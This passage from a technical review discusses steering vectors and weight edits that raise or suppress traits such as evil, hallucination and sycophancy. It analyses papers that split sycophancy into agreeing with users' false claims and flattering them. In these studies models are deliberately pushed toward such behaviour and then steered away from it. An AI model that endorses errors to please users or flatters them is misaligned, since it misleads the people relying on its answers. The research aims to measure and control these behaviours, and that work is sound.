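For vocabulary and sentence structure, this works almost like a dial. The rudeness result is less impressive than its 13% suggests, because the whole range is 0.22 points on a three-point scale, and even the "rude" model scores about neutral. Answers also got worse toward the rude end, with the share that a judge model rated as proper falling from about 0.95 at the polite end to 0.73.

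Prompting was much less precise. When Wang and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for a particular intensity, the deviations, calculated the same way, were between 47% and 91% for every style except sentiment. The deviation for sentiment was only 12%, but the prompts had little effect on that score. Averaging the internal activations of the two fine-tuned models at every layer was about as accurate as averaging their weights, but it requires running both models for every token, whereas averaging the weights produces a single model.

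The calibration doesn't carry over to other models or tasks. Wang and colleagues added the style vectors to the instruction-tuned model and compared how much each score changed per unit of $\lambda$ with the original experiment. On everyday instructions, length changed 1.2 times as much, sentence complexity half as much and sentiment about a third as much. On mathematical word problems, the ratios were 0.38 for length and 0.29 for complexity. The scores still changed in the same direction, including on Chinese text and programming. One reason they give for the different ratios is that the instruction-tuned model starts between the two extremes, which leaves less room to move. Another is that verbosity differs by task, with examples and context lengthening a chat reply and more detailed steps lengthening a solution.

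Wang and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o-mini not to vary several styles at once, but the styles still varied together. Going from the polite model to the rude one raised negative sentiment from 1.89 to 2.54, about half the change produced by the sentiment pair. It also shortened the average word from 1.55 syllables to 1.30, about half the range of the vocabulary pair. But going from positive to negative sentiment moved the rudeness score by only 0.02. The training answers showed the same pattern, so the polite and rude models had learned it from their data. Answer length and vocabulary difficulty were almost independent, since the concise and verbose models used words of the same average length.

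The experiment can't show whether a weight direction separates reading difficulty from formality, because formality was not one of the five measures. In one example, the advanced vocabulary setting changes a good teacher to an "exemplary pedagogue", which is both harder to read and more formal.

### Big Five adapters, scaled and inverted

The Big Five adapters were trained using contrasting examples. For each trait, the researchers trained one adapter to amplify it and another to suppress it. They used pairs of answers to the same question and trained the adapter to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the recipe they adapted, a teacher model writes only the preferred answer. They had the teacher write both, and found that this gave cleaner directions and weaker correlations between traits. A plausible reason is that when the teacher writes only the preferred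 answer, the adapter learns to prefer the teacher's general style as well as the trait. A second stage fine-tuned the model on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other trait, but the traits did not change independently. Like other task vectors, the adapters could be scaled and inverted. Inversion was tested on Gemma 3 27B, whose responses become increasingly frustrated when it works on impossible puzzles over several turns. Inverting the adapter trained to raise neuroticism made the responses calmer, about as much as applying the adapter trained to lower it. Inverting the adapter that lowers neuroticism had roughly the same effect as applying the one that raises it.

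Inverting an amplifier resembles applying a suppressor, which would not be the case if the adapters consisted mostly of side effects of the procedure, since amplifiers and suppressors share those. The amplifier and suppressor for each trait also had a negative cosine similarity. Stronger settings reduced general ability, though less so in larger models.

The original adapters had rank 64, but the trait changes stayed strong even at rank 1. A rank-one change to a matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so a very small edit to each layer is apparently enough to change a personality trait. This raises the question of whether one can write the edit down directly.

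### Weight directions without fine-tuning

Perin and colleagues isolate a behaviour with training-free task vectors, which convert a steering vector into a change to the weights. For each trait, they combine 20 questions with five system prompts that induce the trait and five that suppress it, then sample ten answers to every combination, giving 1,000 answers per side. An LLM judge removes incoherent answers and those that don't follow their system prompt. The remaining answers form the contrast set. The steering vector $s$ is the difference between the two sides' mean activations over the tokens of these answers, and dividing it by its length gives the unit vector $\bar s = s / \lVert s \rVert$.

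The next step is to find a change to a weight matrix $W$ that pushes the matrix's output along $\bar s$. An outer product does so for any input $x$:

$$(\bar s\, q^\top)\,x = (q^\top x)\,\bar s.$$

For any input, the added output is a multiple of $\bar s$. The vector $q$ determines the size and sign of that multiple, so the remaining problem is to choose $q$.

For this Perin and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

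$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the output direction to which $W$ sends it, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which $W$ stretches it. The $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If $\mu$ is the average input that the matrix receives on the same set of answers, the update is

$$\Delta W = \bar s\, q^\top, \qquad q = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \operatorname{sign}(\mu^\top v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

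Two properties follow in a line each. Because the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the length of $q$ depends only on the singular values, and the update is exactly as large as the original matrix:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \lVert \bar s \rVert\,\lVert q \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2} = \lVert W \rVert_F.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A coefficient of 0.04 therefore changes a matrix by 4% of its own size, whatever the layer. The other property is that the average input moves in the intended direction:

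$$\Delta W \mu = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\,\lvert \mu^\top v_i \rvert\Big)\,\bar s.$$

The sign term produces the absolute values. Without it, positive and negative contributions could cancel out or even reverse the push. It also removes an ambiguity, since flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves $W$ unchanged but would otherwise change $q$.

A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let

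$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar s = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 2 and 1, and the input directions are the two axes. The average input is positive along the horizontal axis and negative along the vertical one, so $q = (2, -1)$ and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.6 \\ 1.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W \mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 \\ 2.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

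The result is three times $\bar s$. Without the sign term, $q$ would be $(2, 1)$ and the push would be only $\bar s$. Both $W$ and $\Delta W$ have a norm of $\sqrt 5$. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the output for the average input moves from $(2, -1)$ to about $(2.07, -0.90)$.

The update is guaranteed to push the output toward the trait only for the average input. For the input $(1, 3)$, $q^\top x$ is $2 - 3 = -1$, so the same update pushes the output away from the trait. A steering vector adds the same amount for every input, whereas the amount this update adds depends on the input. That could make the edit more selective about context or just less predictable, and the ability scores don't distinguish between the two. A multiple of $\mu$ scaled to the same length as $q$ would also match the norm and push the average input the right way, so the case for the singular value decomposition is mostly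 empirical.

Perin and colleagues applied the update to the matrices that write into the residual stream the output of attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. They edited 6 to 17 layers, with coefficients from 0.03 to 0.05. When every trait uses the same $\mu$, the update is linear in the steering vector, which makes combined edits possible.

### Five methods on three traits

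On the Persona Vectors benchmark, they compared the result with activation steering at one layer, a plain task vector, contrastive weight steering and Steer2Edit. The benchmark has 20 test questions for each of three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination, or making things up), and trait scores run from 0 to 100. Steer2Edit, from 2026, also turns a steering vector into rank-one weight changes, but it edits model components that align with the steering direction.

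For amplification, each method used its highest-scoring setting with a coherence of at least 70. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the trait score first and accuracy on GSM8K, the mathematical word problems, after the slash:

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00 / 77.10 | 17.03 / 77.10 | 3.60 / 77.10 |
| Activation steering | 14.06 / 75.82 | 61.51 / 73.09 | 63.86 / 75.44 |
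| Steer2Edit | 26.69 / 74.91 | 89.25 / 76.27 | 81.44 / 73.77 |
| Training-free task vector | 63.26 / 76.42 | 98.55 / 73.39 | 94.64 / 74.53 |
| Plain task vector | 95.62 / 59.97 | 94.54 / 76.42 | 89.55 / 75.97 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 90.67 / 74.45 | 99.09 / 36.09 | 87.13 / 77.41 |

The training-free vector matches the fine-tuned methods on two traits but not on evil. Its evil score of 63.26 came with a coherence of 70.55, barely above the threshold, so a larger coefficient was probably not an option. Perin and colleagues found that middling averages like this often came from strongly evil answers to some questions and hardly any to others, not from moderate malice in every answer. This differs from the smooth control that Wang and colleagues reported, which matters to anyone who wants to set the amount of a trait.

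The difference between the two fine-tuned methods is harder to interpret. For evil, subtracting the opposite kept nearly all of the trait and avoided most of the damage to GSM8K, as expected from the cancellation argument. For hallucination, the plain task vector did almost no damage, while the contrastive one cut GSM8K accuracy by more than half. But the two methods differed in more than the subtraction. The plain version was trained for five epochs, and the contrastive version for at most 100 steps at a fifth of the learning rate. Perin and colleagues then multiplied the contrastive difference by 4 or 6, which also multiplied whatever had failed to cancel.

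Activation steering worked much better in Qwen 2.5 7B, where it raised the sycophancy score from 4.35 to 90.46, slightly above the training-free vector's 89.78, and reached 88.96 for hallucination. Its weakness in Llama may be partly due to the range of settings tested. The best coefficient for sycophancy was the largest one tried, though this was also true of the training-free vector. Steering also acted on only one layer, while the weight edits covered several. To test whether this mattered, Perin and colleagues restricted both methods to layer 16 of Llama, varied the coefficient, and found that the weight edit still had the better trade-off between trait score and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They conclude that the advantage comes from changing the weights.

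For suppression, they gave the model system prompts that elicit each trait and reversed the sign of every edit. Lower trait scores are now better:

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.42 / 77.10 | 97.53 / 77.10 | 92.06 / 77.10 |
| Activation steering | 58.67 / 74.91 | 79.13 / 77.26 | 53.65 / 76.27 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.13 / 77.10 | 5.31 / 75.36 | 5.31 / 72.78 |
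| Training-free task vector | 0.49 / 76.72 | 1.85 / 78.54 | 14.62 / 77.03 |
| Plain task vector | 8.59 / 75.89 | 26.02 / 75.59 | 32.29 / 76.72 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 1.64 / 77.18 | 3.26 / 0.30 | 24.91 / 77.63 |

Steer2Edit suppresses sycophancy best, but it lowers MMLU accuracy by about six points, while the training-free vector leaves it intact. The strangest entry is the 0.30 for contrastive weight steering. That model still scored 64.21% on MMLU, so it had kept most of its knowledge. It may have stopped giving usable answers to open questions, for instance by declining to give a number, which would also count as not hallucinating. Qwen collapsed in a similar way after Steer2Edit suppressed hallucination, with coherence of 0.09 out of 100 and MMLU accuracy of 24.11%, about the level of guessing.

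Perin and colleagues chose all of these settings for amplification and simply reversed them for suppression, so some of the failures may be due more to the settings than to the methods. But on these two models, the training-free vector was the only weight edit that never caused a large loss of ability in either direction. Its largest drop was about six points on GSM8K, when it suppressed hallucination in Qwen.

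### Which other traits moved

A high trait score with intact MMLU and GSM8K accuracy doesn't show that only the named trait changed. For the training-free vectors there is some direct evidence about other traits, because Perin and colleagues measured all three traits after suppressing each one alone:

| Model | Suppressed trait | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 |
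| Llama 3.1 | Evil | 0.49 | 93.79 | 71.32 |
| Llama 3.1 | Hallucination | 26.22 | 1.85 | 50.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | Sycophancy | 63.29 | 89.27 | 14.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 69.85 | 79.94 | 64.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Evil | 0.17 | 69.79 | 37.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Hallucination | 0.02 | 0.14 | 6.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Sycophancy | 42.70 | 57.76 | 3.14 |

Every edit lowered every trait. The selectivity ratio is the change in the target behaviour divided by the largest change in any other measured behaviour. In Llama, it is 4.6 for evil (94.93 divided by 20.74) and 2.4 for sycophancy. For hallucination, it is only 1.4 in Llama and 1.1 in Qwen, although both edits look nearly perfect by the trait score alone. Qwen's hallucination vector removed evil slightly more thoroughly than its evil vector did.

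The three traits may share something in the model, such as a tendency to say what isn't true. But each score comes from a model under a system prompt that asks for bad behaviour, and each vector comes from answers under similar prompts. Subtracting the vector might therefore make the model less likely to follow such prompts in general, which would lower all three scores together. One could test this by asking the edited model to play a harmless character, such as a pirate, and checking whether it still does so.

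A further problem is that sycophancy results depend heavily on the test. On the benchmark's open questions, the training-free vector raised Llama's sycophancy score from 3.60 to 94.64. Perin and colleagues also ran older tests of whether a model sides with the user's stated opinion. There, the same vector raised the score from 95.25 to 97.88 on questions about language technology and from 91.16 to 94.40 on philosophy, but lowered it from 83.48 to 82.67 on politics. The first two scores had little room to rise. But the unedited model already sided with users on the large majority of questions in the older tests while scoring under 4 for sycophancy on the benchmark, so the two kinds of test can't be measuring the same behaviour.

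## Splitting sycophancy into agreement and praise

Tests of sycophancy could disagree in this way if the word covers several behaviours. A model can endorse a false claim without flattering the user, and it can flatter users while correcting them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether difference-in-means vectors can control these behaviours separately. It is the clearest test so far of whether one named trait contains several controllable ones.

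### Three behaviours in one subtraction problem

Suppose a user believes that 18 - 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model also answers 5, it shows sycophantic agreement, because it repeats a claim that is wrong. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement. There are four combinations:

| | Model answers 6 | Model answers 5 |
|---|---|---|
| User claims 6 | Genuine agreement | Incorrect disagreement |
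| User claims 5 | Correct disagreement | Sycophantic agreement |

Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, and it can accompany any of the four. "You are brilliant. I think 18 - 12 = 5" contains both sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues built their examples from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and, independently, whether the answer included praise. Praise and agreement probably often occur together in ordinary conversation, so a vector computed from such conversations would contain some of both. Varying praise independently cancels most of the agreement out of the praise vector.

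They also varied the wording of the praise and added sentences that resemble praise but aren't. "That's a passable question" comments on the question without flattering anyone, and "You are not exceptional" negates a flattering adjective. Without such controls, the vector might only detect that some remark comes before the answer.

The design includes genuine agreement but no genuine praise. Arithmetic can show whether a claim is true, but whether someone deserves praise depends on context. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided having to judge this by introducing the user as, for example, a maths professor at Caltech, who wouldn't deserve to be called brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18. All the praise in their data is therefore excessive, so the study can't show whether a vector could reduce flattery without also reducing deserved praise.

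Agreement with a false claim is only sycophantic if the model knows better, and often it doesn't. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, added a false expert opinion to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 then chose the expert's answer in 80% of cases, but in only 54% did it abandon a correct answer to do so. To exclude mere ignorance, Vennemeyer and colleagues first asked each question neutrally, with no opinion from the user, and kept it only if it met four conditions:

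- The correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely one.
- This margin also held when they reworded the question.
- The model concentrated its probability on few answers (an entropy of at most 1.5 nats).
- The model usually gave the correct answer when they sampled it repeatedly.

### How the directions change from layer to layer

For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer from the activations at the token that ends the response. The choice of token matters a lot. In Llama 3.3 70B, vectors from this token separated the examples almost perfectly, and the vectors from arithmetic and factual claims had a cosine similarity of 0.68. Vectors from two tokens earlier separated the examples much less well, and the similarity was -0.12.

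They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher along the vector than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In Qwen3-30B, the AUROC for distinguishing sycophantic from genuine agreement was 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was already separable by layer 8.

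Of 10,000 examples of sycophantic agreement, the early-layer classifier mislabelled 4,213 as genuine agreement and only 24 as disagreement. The activations in those layers show whether the answer matches the user's claim, but carry little information about whether the claim is right.

The angles between the vectors fit this picture. Vennemeyer and colleagues combined the vectors from all nine datasets, took the dominant direction for each behaviour and compared them:

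| Layers of Qwen3-30B | Cosine similarity of the two agreement directions |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | about 0.99 |
| 20 | about 0.6 |
| 25 | about 0.07 |
| 35 and later | rises again moderately |

The praise direction's similarity to the directions for both kinds of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the two kinds of agreement separately and doesn't just have one overactive agreement feature. But two simpler features would produce the same angles. Suppose that the activations contain a vector $a$ whenever the model agrees with the user, and a perpendicular vector $f$ whenever its answer is false. The average activation is then $a$ for genuine agreement, $a + f$ for sycophantic agreement, $f$ for incorrect disagreement and zero for correct disagreement,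 apart from whatever all four share. With equally many examples of each, subtracting the average of the other three cases gives

$$w_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a + f), \qquad w_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a - f), \qquad \cos(w_{\text{syc}}, w_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert f\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is right, $f$ is short and the cosine similarity is close to 1. The similarity falls towards 0 as the length of $f$ approaches that of $a$, and reaches 0.07 when $f$ is about 93% as long as $a$. Sycophantic agreement would then be a combination of agreeing and being wrong, with no separate feature of its own.

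Selective steering is possible even without a separate mechanism for each behaviour. When the user's claim is false, both parts of $a + f$ push the model towards repeating it. When the claim is true, $a$ pushes towards the user's answer and $f$ pushes away from it, so they roughly cancel.

There is some evidence against the two-feature account. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike et al., 2026) compared its sycophancy direction with "truthful" directions from earlier research and found limited overlap. With $f$ 93% as long as $a$, the similarity between $a + f$ and $f$ would be about 0.68, which is more than limited overlap. The comparison is indirect, though. Sycophancy was also detectable in the residual stream, but steering worked best in a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on. A direction in those heads need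 not match one in the residual stream.

### What steering changed

To find out whether the separate directions also have separate effects on the text, Vennemeyer and colleagues added each vector to the residual stream, one layer at a time, and measured all three behaviours on examples that they hadn't used to compute the vectors. They summarised the result with the selectivity ratio,

$$s = \frac{\lvert \Delta_{\text{target}} \rvert}{\max(\epsilon,\ \lvert \Delta_{\text{other}} \rvert)},$$

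where $\epsilon$ is a floor of one percentage point that prevents the ratio from becoming enormous when the other behaviours barely move.

In Qwen3-30B, the sycophantic agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.63 percentage points and the next most affected behaviour by 1.02, a ratio of about 16. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise vector changed praise by 38.75 points and one of the agreement behaviours by 7.89, a ratio of about 5. A side effect of nearly 8 points would matter in most applications.

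An earlier version of the paper gave 36.8 for praise in the same Llama model because it averaged the ratio over layers. Averaging ratios can be misleading. Suppose steering changes the target by 40 points at each of two layers, with no cross-effect at one and a cross-effect of 16 points at the other. The ratios are 40 (because of the floor) and 2.5, which average about 21, although the average target change is only five times the average cross-effect.

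When the cross-effects are below the floor, the ratio is also just the target change divided by a number that the researchers chose. With a floor of 1 point, a ratio of 20 then means the same as a change of 20 points. For sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B, at a coefficient of 2, lowering the floor from 1 point to 0.1 made the selectivity exactly ten times as high. This suggests that the cross-effects were tiny, and Vennemeyer and colleagues take it as a sign that their conclusions don't depend on the floor. Reporting both changes, as with 16.63 and 1.02, is more informative than reporting the ratio.

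A bigger problem is that, before any steering, genuine agreement was already at its maximum of about 50% of answers and sycophantic agreement was near 0%. Half of the users' claims were true, and the filter had removed every question on which the model was unsure, so the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down.

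A single vector for agreement in general would give the same results. Adding it would make the model accept false claims but couldn't raise genuine agreement any further. Subtracting it would make the model reject true claims but couldn't lower sycophantic agreement any further. In both cases, only the intended behaviour would change. So these experiments are better evidence that praise is separate from agreement than that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other.

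Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by making the model complete a reply that began with "you are", limiting the output to one adjective, and having a classifier label the result as negative, neutral or positive. The classifier was 97.9% accurate on held-out examples, but the procedure only measures which adjective a model chooses when it has to describe the user. Users complain about compliments that the model volunteers in ordinary answers, and the procedure doesn't measure how often that happens. A vector that made all adjectives more positive would also score well.

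### Removing one behaviour and looking for the others

Vennemeyer and colleagues checked the separation in another way, by deleting one behaviour's directions from the activations. If two behaviours shared a direction, deleting one should make the other undetectable too. They collected the vectors for a behaviour from all the datasets, computed a set of perpendicular unit vectors $U$ that spans them, and subtracted the part of each activation $h$ that lies in that subspace:

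$$\tilde h = h - UU^\top h.$$

Deleting the subspace for sycophantic agreement reduced the AUROC for that behaviour to between 0.44 and 0.55, roughly chance level. Deleting the praise subspace did not affect detection of either kind of agreement. Deleting the subspace for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect in layers 1 to 10, where the two directions nearly coincide, but not in later layers. The results were similar in four other models.

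Much of this result follows from the angles between the directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.07, deleting one leaves 99.8% of the other's length, so detection should still work. At layer 20, where the similarity is 0.6, 80% would remain. The test still adds information, because the deleted subspace contains the directions from all the datasets and so covers variants of the behaviour that a single average direction would miss.

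They then repeated the steering in Qwen3-30B after removing the subspaces of the other two behaviours from each vector. The vectors still changed their targets selectively. This rules out, for instance, that the praise vector worked only because it contained some of the agreement directions. The problem with the agreement rates remains, because they started from the same maximum and minimum as before.

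### Why one vector for "sycophancy" can still work

Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a result from Nora Belrose to explain how earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector if praise and agreement are separate. The result, published in 2023 on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, is that the difference-in-means direction is worst-case optimal for editing a concept by adding a vector. Roughly, the difference in means is the safest direction to use if one doesn't know which direction in the activations represents the concept.

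A short calculation shows why it is safe. Let $\delta$ be the difference in means, and let $u$ be any direction along which the examples with the concept score higher on average than those without it. The gap between the two average scores is

$$u^\top \bar h_+ - u^\top \bar h_- = u^\top \delta > 0.$$

Adding $\alpha\delta$ to an activation changes its score along $u$ by $\alpha\,u^\top\delta$. If $\alpha$ is positive, this change is positive for every such $u$, so steering with $\delta$ raises all of these scores, regardless of which of them affects the model's output.

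If half of the positive examples in a contrast set flatter the user and the other half agree with false claims, the difference in means is the average of a praise vector and an agreement vector. When these two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and adding it strengthens both behaviours. Strengthening both with one vector is therefore not evidence that sycophancy is a single behaviour. Subtracting the vector to stop a model from endorsing errors will also make the model less complimentary.

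The guarantee applies only to scores computed from the activations, so it doesn't cover how much the text will change or whether it will stay coherent. It is also limited to concepts that differ between the two halves of the contrast set. If none of the positive examples contain flattery, the resulting vector may not affect flattery.

### A test on common misconceptions

The agreement vectors faced a harder test on 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One asks what is underneath Denver airport and adds that the user thinks it's a secret military base but isn't sure. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not filter these questions by what the model knew. They steered Qwen3-30B at layer 46, with a coefficient of 32 in either direction:

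| Vector | Coefficient | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic agreement | -32 | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Sycophantic agreement | +32 | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Genuine agreement | -32 | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Genuine agreement | +32 | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Praise | -32 | 50.0% | 6.2% |
| Praise | +32 | 50.0% | 6.2% |

The selectivity was 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. All the cross-effects were below the divisor's floor of one percentage point, so these ratios equal the largest target changes in percentage points. The paper's earlier version divided by the cross-effects without a floor and reported 25.7 for sycophantic agreement from the same rates.

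Although the effects are small, this is a better test of whether the two kinds of agreement are separate, because neither rate started at its limit. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised genuine agreement by nearly half, from 6.2% to 9.1%, while sycophantic agreement rose by less than one point. A vector for agreement in general should have raised both rates noticeably. The opposite case is less clear, because subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered sycophantic agreement by 9% of its starting value but also lowered genuine agreement by 3% of its own.

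The vector does little to stop a model from endorsing misconceptions. Even at eight times the coefficient used in the main arithmetic experiments, it eliminated only about one in eleven sycophantic answers. Some of the remaining answers may not have been sycophantic, since a model that has learned the same misconception as the user would agree even if it were not sycophantic.

The paper also gives a selectivity of 14.3 for praise on this test, which is puzzling because the dataset contains no praise. The vector came from a different dataset of factual claims. The figure can't be derived from the appendix table for the test, which lists only the two agreement rates. The praise score most likely comes from the "you are" completions, as in the other experiments. If so, and if the one-point floor applied, 14.3 would be the change in that score. The table shows that the praise vector moved the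 agreement rates by at most 0.2 points, but the 14.3 figure is not evidence that the vector changed how much the model praised users in its answers to these questions.

Arithmetic may also be an unusual subject for studying agreement. Celebi and colleagues report that models followed the false expert in 43% of cases in elementary mathematics but 94% in international law. Vectors from a subject where models are relatively hard to mislead may miss part of what happens where they are easily misled. Genadi and colleagues instead trained their probes (linear classifiers on activations) on TruthfulQA, and the probes transferred well to other sets of factual questions. The influential attention heads they found attended disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. This suggests that such doubt is one cause of sycophantic changes of answer, but a bare "I believe 18 - 12 = 5" expresses hardly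 any.

### Forms of sycophancy that remain to be separated

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated three behaviours, mostly in synthetic data and only with linear methods. A difference in means yields one direction, so it could miss a behaviour that the model represents differently in different contexts. The researchers also left out forms of sycophancy that involve neither a checkable claim nor a compliment.

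A benchmark called ELEPHANT covers several of these. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's theory of face, the favourable image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. As Celebi and colleagues summarise it, the benchmark tests four ways in which a model can protect the user's face:

- **Validation** means affirming the user's feelings or conduct, for example by telling someone that they were right to be angry.
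- **Indirectness** means hedging where plain advice would be more useful.
- **Framing acceptance** means going along with an assumption in the question. Asked how to make a sister apologise, a model might suggest ways to do it without considering whether she did anything wrong.
- **Moral sycophancy** means endorsing incompatible moral claims, such as siding with whichever party to a quarrel is asking.

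Some of these probably overlap with the behaviours already discussed. Validation resembles praise, but a model can tell users that their anger is justified without complimenting them. Indirectness could look the same as honest uncertainty, so a vector that reduces it might also make the model overconfident.

Some evidence suggests that different forms of sycophancy vary separately. Another benchmark, Syco-bench, tests whether a model takes the user's side, mirrors the user's views, judges a statement by who made it, and accepts delusions. Celebi and colleagues report correlations below 0.3 between its tests. Separate behaviours would be expected to produce low correlations, but they note that the tests may also have blind spots. Low correlations also don't show that a vector could change one behaviour without changing the others.

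Repeating the arithmetic experiment for ELEPHANT's four forms of sycophancy would require different measurements, because most personal advice has no correct answer that could separate justified from sycophantic validation. ELEPHANT instead compares models with people, and finds that models affirm users far more than people do. Moral sycophancy cannot be detected from a single answer, because siding with one party may be reasonable. Measuring it requires presenting the same quarrel from both sides and checking whether the model's verdict changes with the person asking.

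## How correlated attributes enter one vector and how to remove them

Vennemeyer and colleagues could vary praise and agreement independently because they wrote their own examples, but most contrast sets come from data in which attributes occur together. Suppose someone collects formal and informal texts to make a steering vector for formality, and 80% of the formal texts use difficult words but only 20% of the informal ones do. Difficult vocabulary is then a confound, an attribute that is more common in one half of the contrast set than in the other.

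Assume that formality adds a vector $t$ to the activations, difficult words add a vector $u$, and everything else contributes the same average $c$ to both halves. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of formal and informal texts with difficult words, the two averages and their difference are

$$\bar h_+ = c + t + p_+u, \qquad \bar h_- = c + p_-u, \qquad v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_- = t + (p_+ - p_-)\,u.$$

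With 80% and 20%, this gives $v = t + 0.6u$. If $t$ and $u$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine similarities are

$$\cos(v, t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.86, \qquad \cos(v, u) = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{1 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.51.$$

Steering with $v$ therefore makes text harder to read as well as more formal. Collecting more texts from the same source doesn't remove the 0.6, because it only averages out random variation between texts.

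The calculation assumes that both attributes shift the activations by the same amount. If $u$ is three times as long as $t$, the same split produces a vector whose cosine similarity is 0.49 with the target and 0.87 with the confound. A prominent attribute such as topic can therefore dominate a vector intended for another attribute.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, created this situation deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the example instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their vector for each concept was the average activation for that concept minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed dataset, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849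 with the topic direction, so its component along that direction was 1.6 times as long as the rest. The steering score, which combines the presence of the concept with fluency and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one.

### Balancing the examples

If difficult words are equally common in both halves, whatever their share, $p_+ - p_-$ is zero and $v = t$. Contrast sets of multiple-choice questions often balance the answer letter in this way. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which assigns the letters at random, so "A" marks the desired answer in about half of the pairs. Random assignment still leaves a small difference between the shares, which would typically be about 0.05 for the 340 pairs in the paper's corrigibility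 dataset. Using each letter for the desired answer in exactly half of the pairs would remove it.

One can also balance an existing dataset by reweighting it. In the formality example, this means computing the difference between formal and informal texts once for texts with difficult words and once for texts with easy words, then averaging the two:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac12\left(\bar h_{+,\text{hard}} - \bar h_{-,\text{hard}}\right) + \tfrac12\left(\bar h_{+,\text{easy}} - \bar h_{-,\text{easy}}\right) = t.$$

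This method also makes the estimate noisier. With 100 formal and 100 informal texts, two of the four groups contain only 20 texts each, and the random error in the vector grows by 25% if the texts vary equally in every group.

Balancing can change a vector considerably. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) averaged the vectors from six encodings of the same answers. Before rescaling, the average was about 75% as long as the separate vectors, which implies a typical cosine similarity of about 0.47 if the six have equal length. The balanced vector had a much smaller effect than the original on questions in the encoding that had produced the original (a gain of 1.255 instead of 4.624). It had a larger effect when the model completed the answer label directly. Much of the original vector's apparent strength seems to have depended on the encoding.

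All of this requires knowing which attributes to balance. Researchers can easily count difficult words, but they may not think to check whether their formal texts mention money more often than their informal ones. Xenos and colleagues point out that a deliberately balanced dataset can still have hidden imbalances. The number of attributes is also a problem. Balancing each attribute separately is enough if their contributions to the activations add up, but if they interact, their combinations must be balanced too. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, whereas many of the vectors in the taxonomy of 67 behaviours came from about 50 pairs of prompts.

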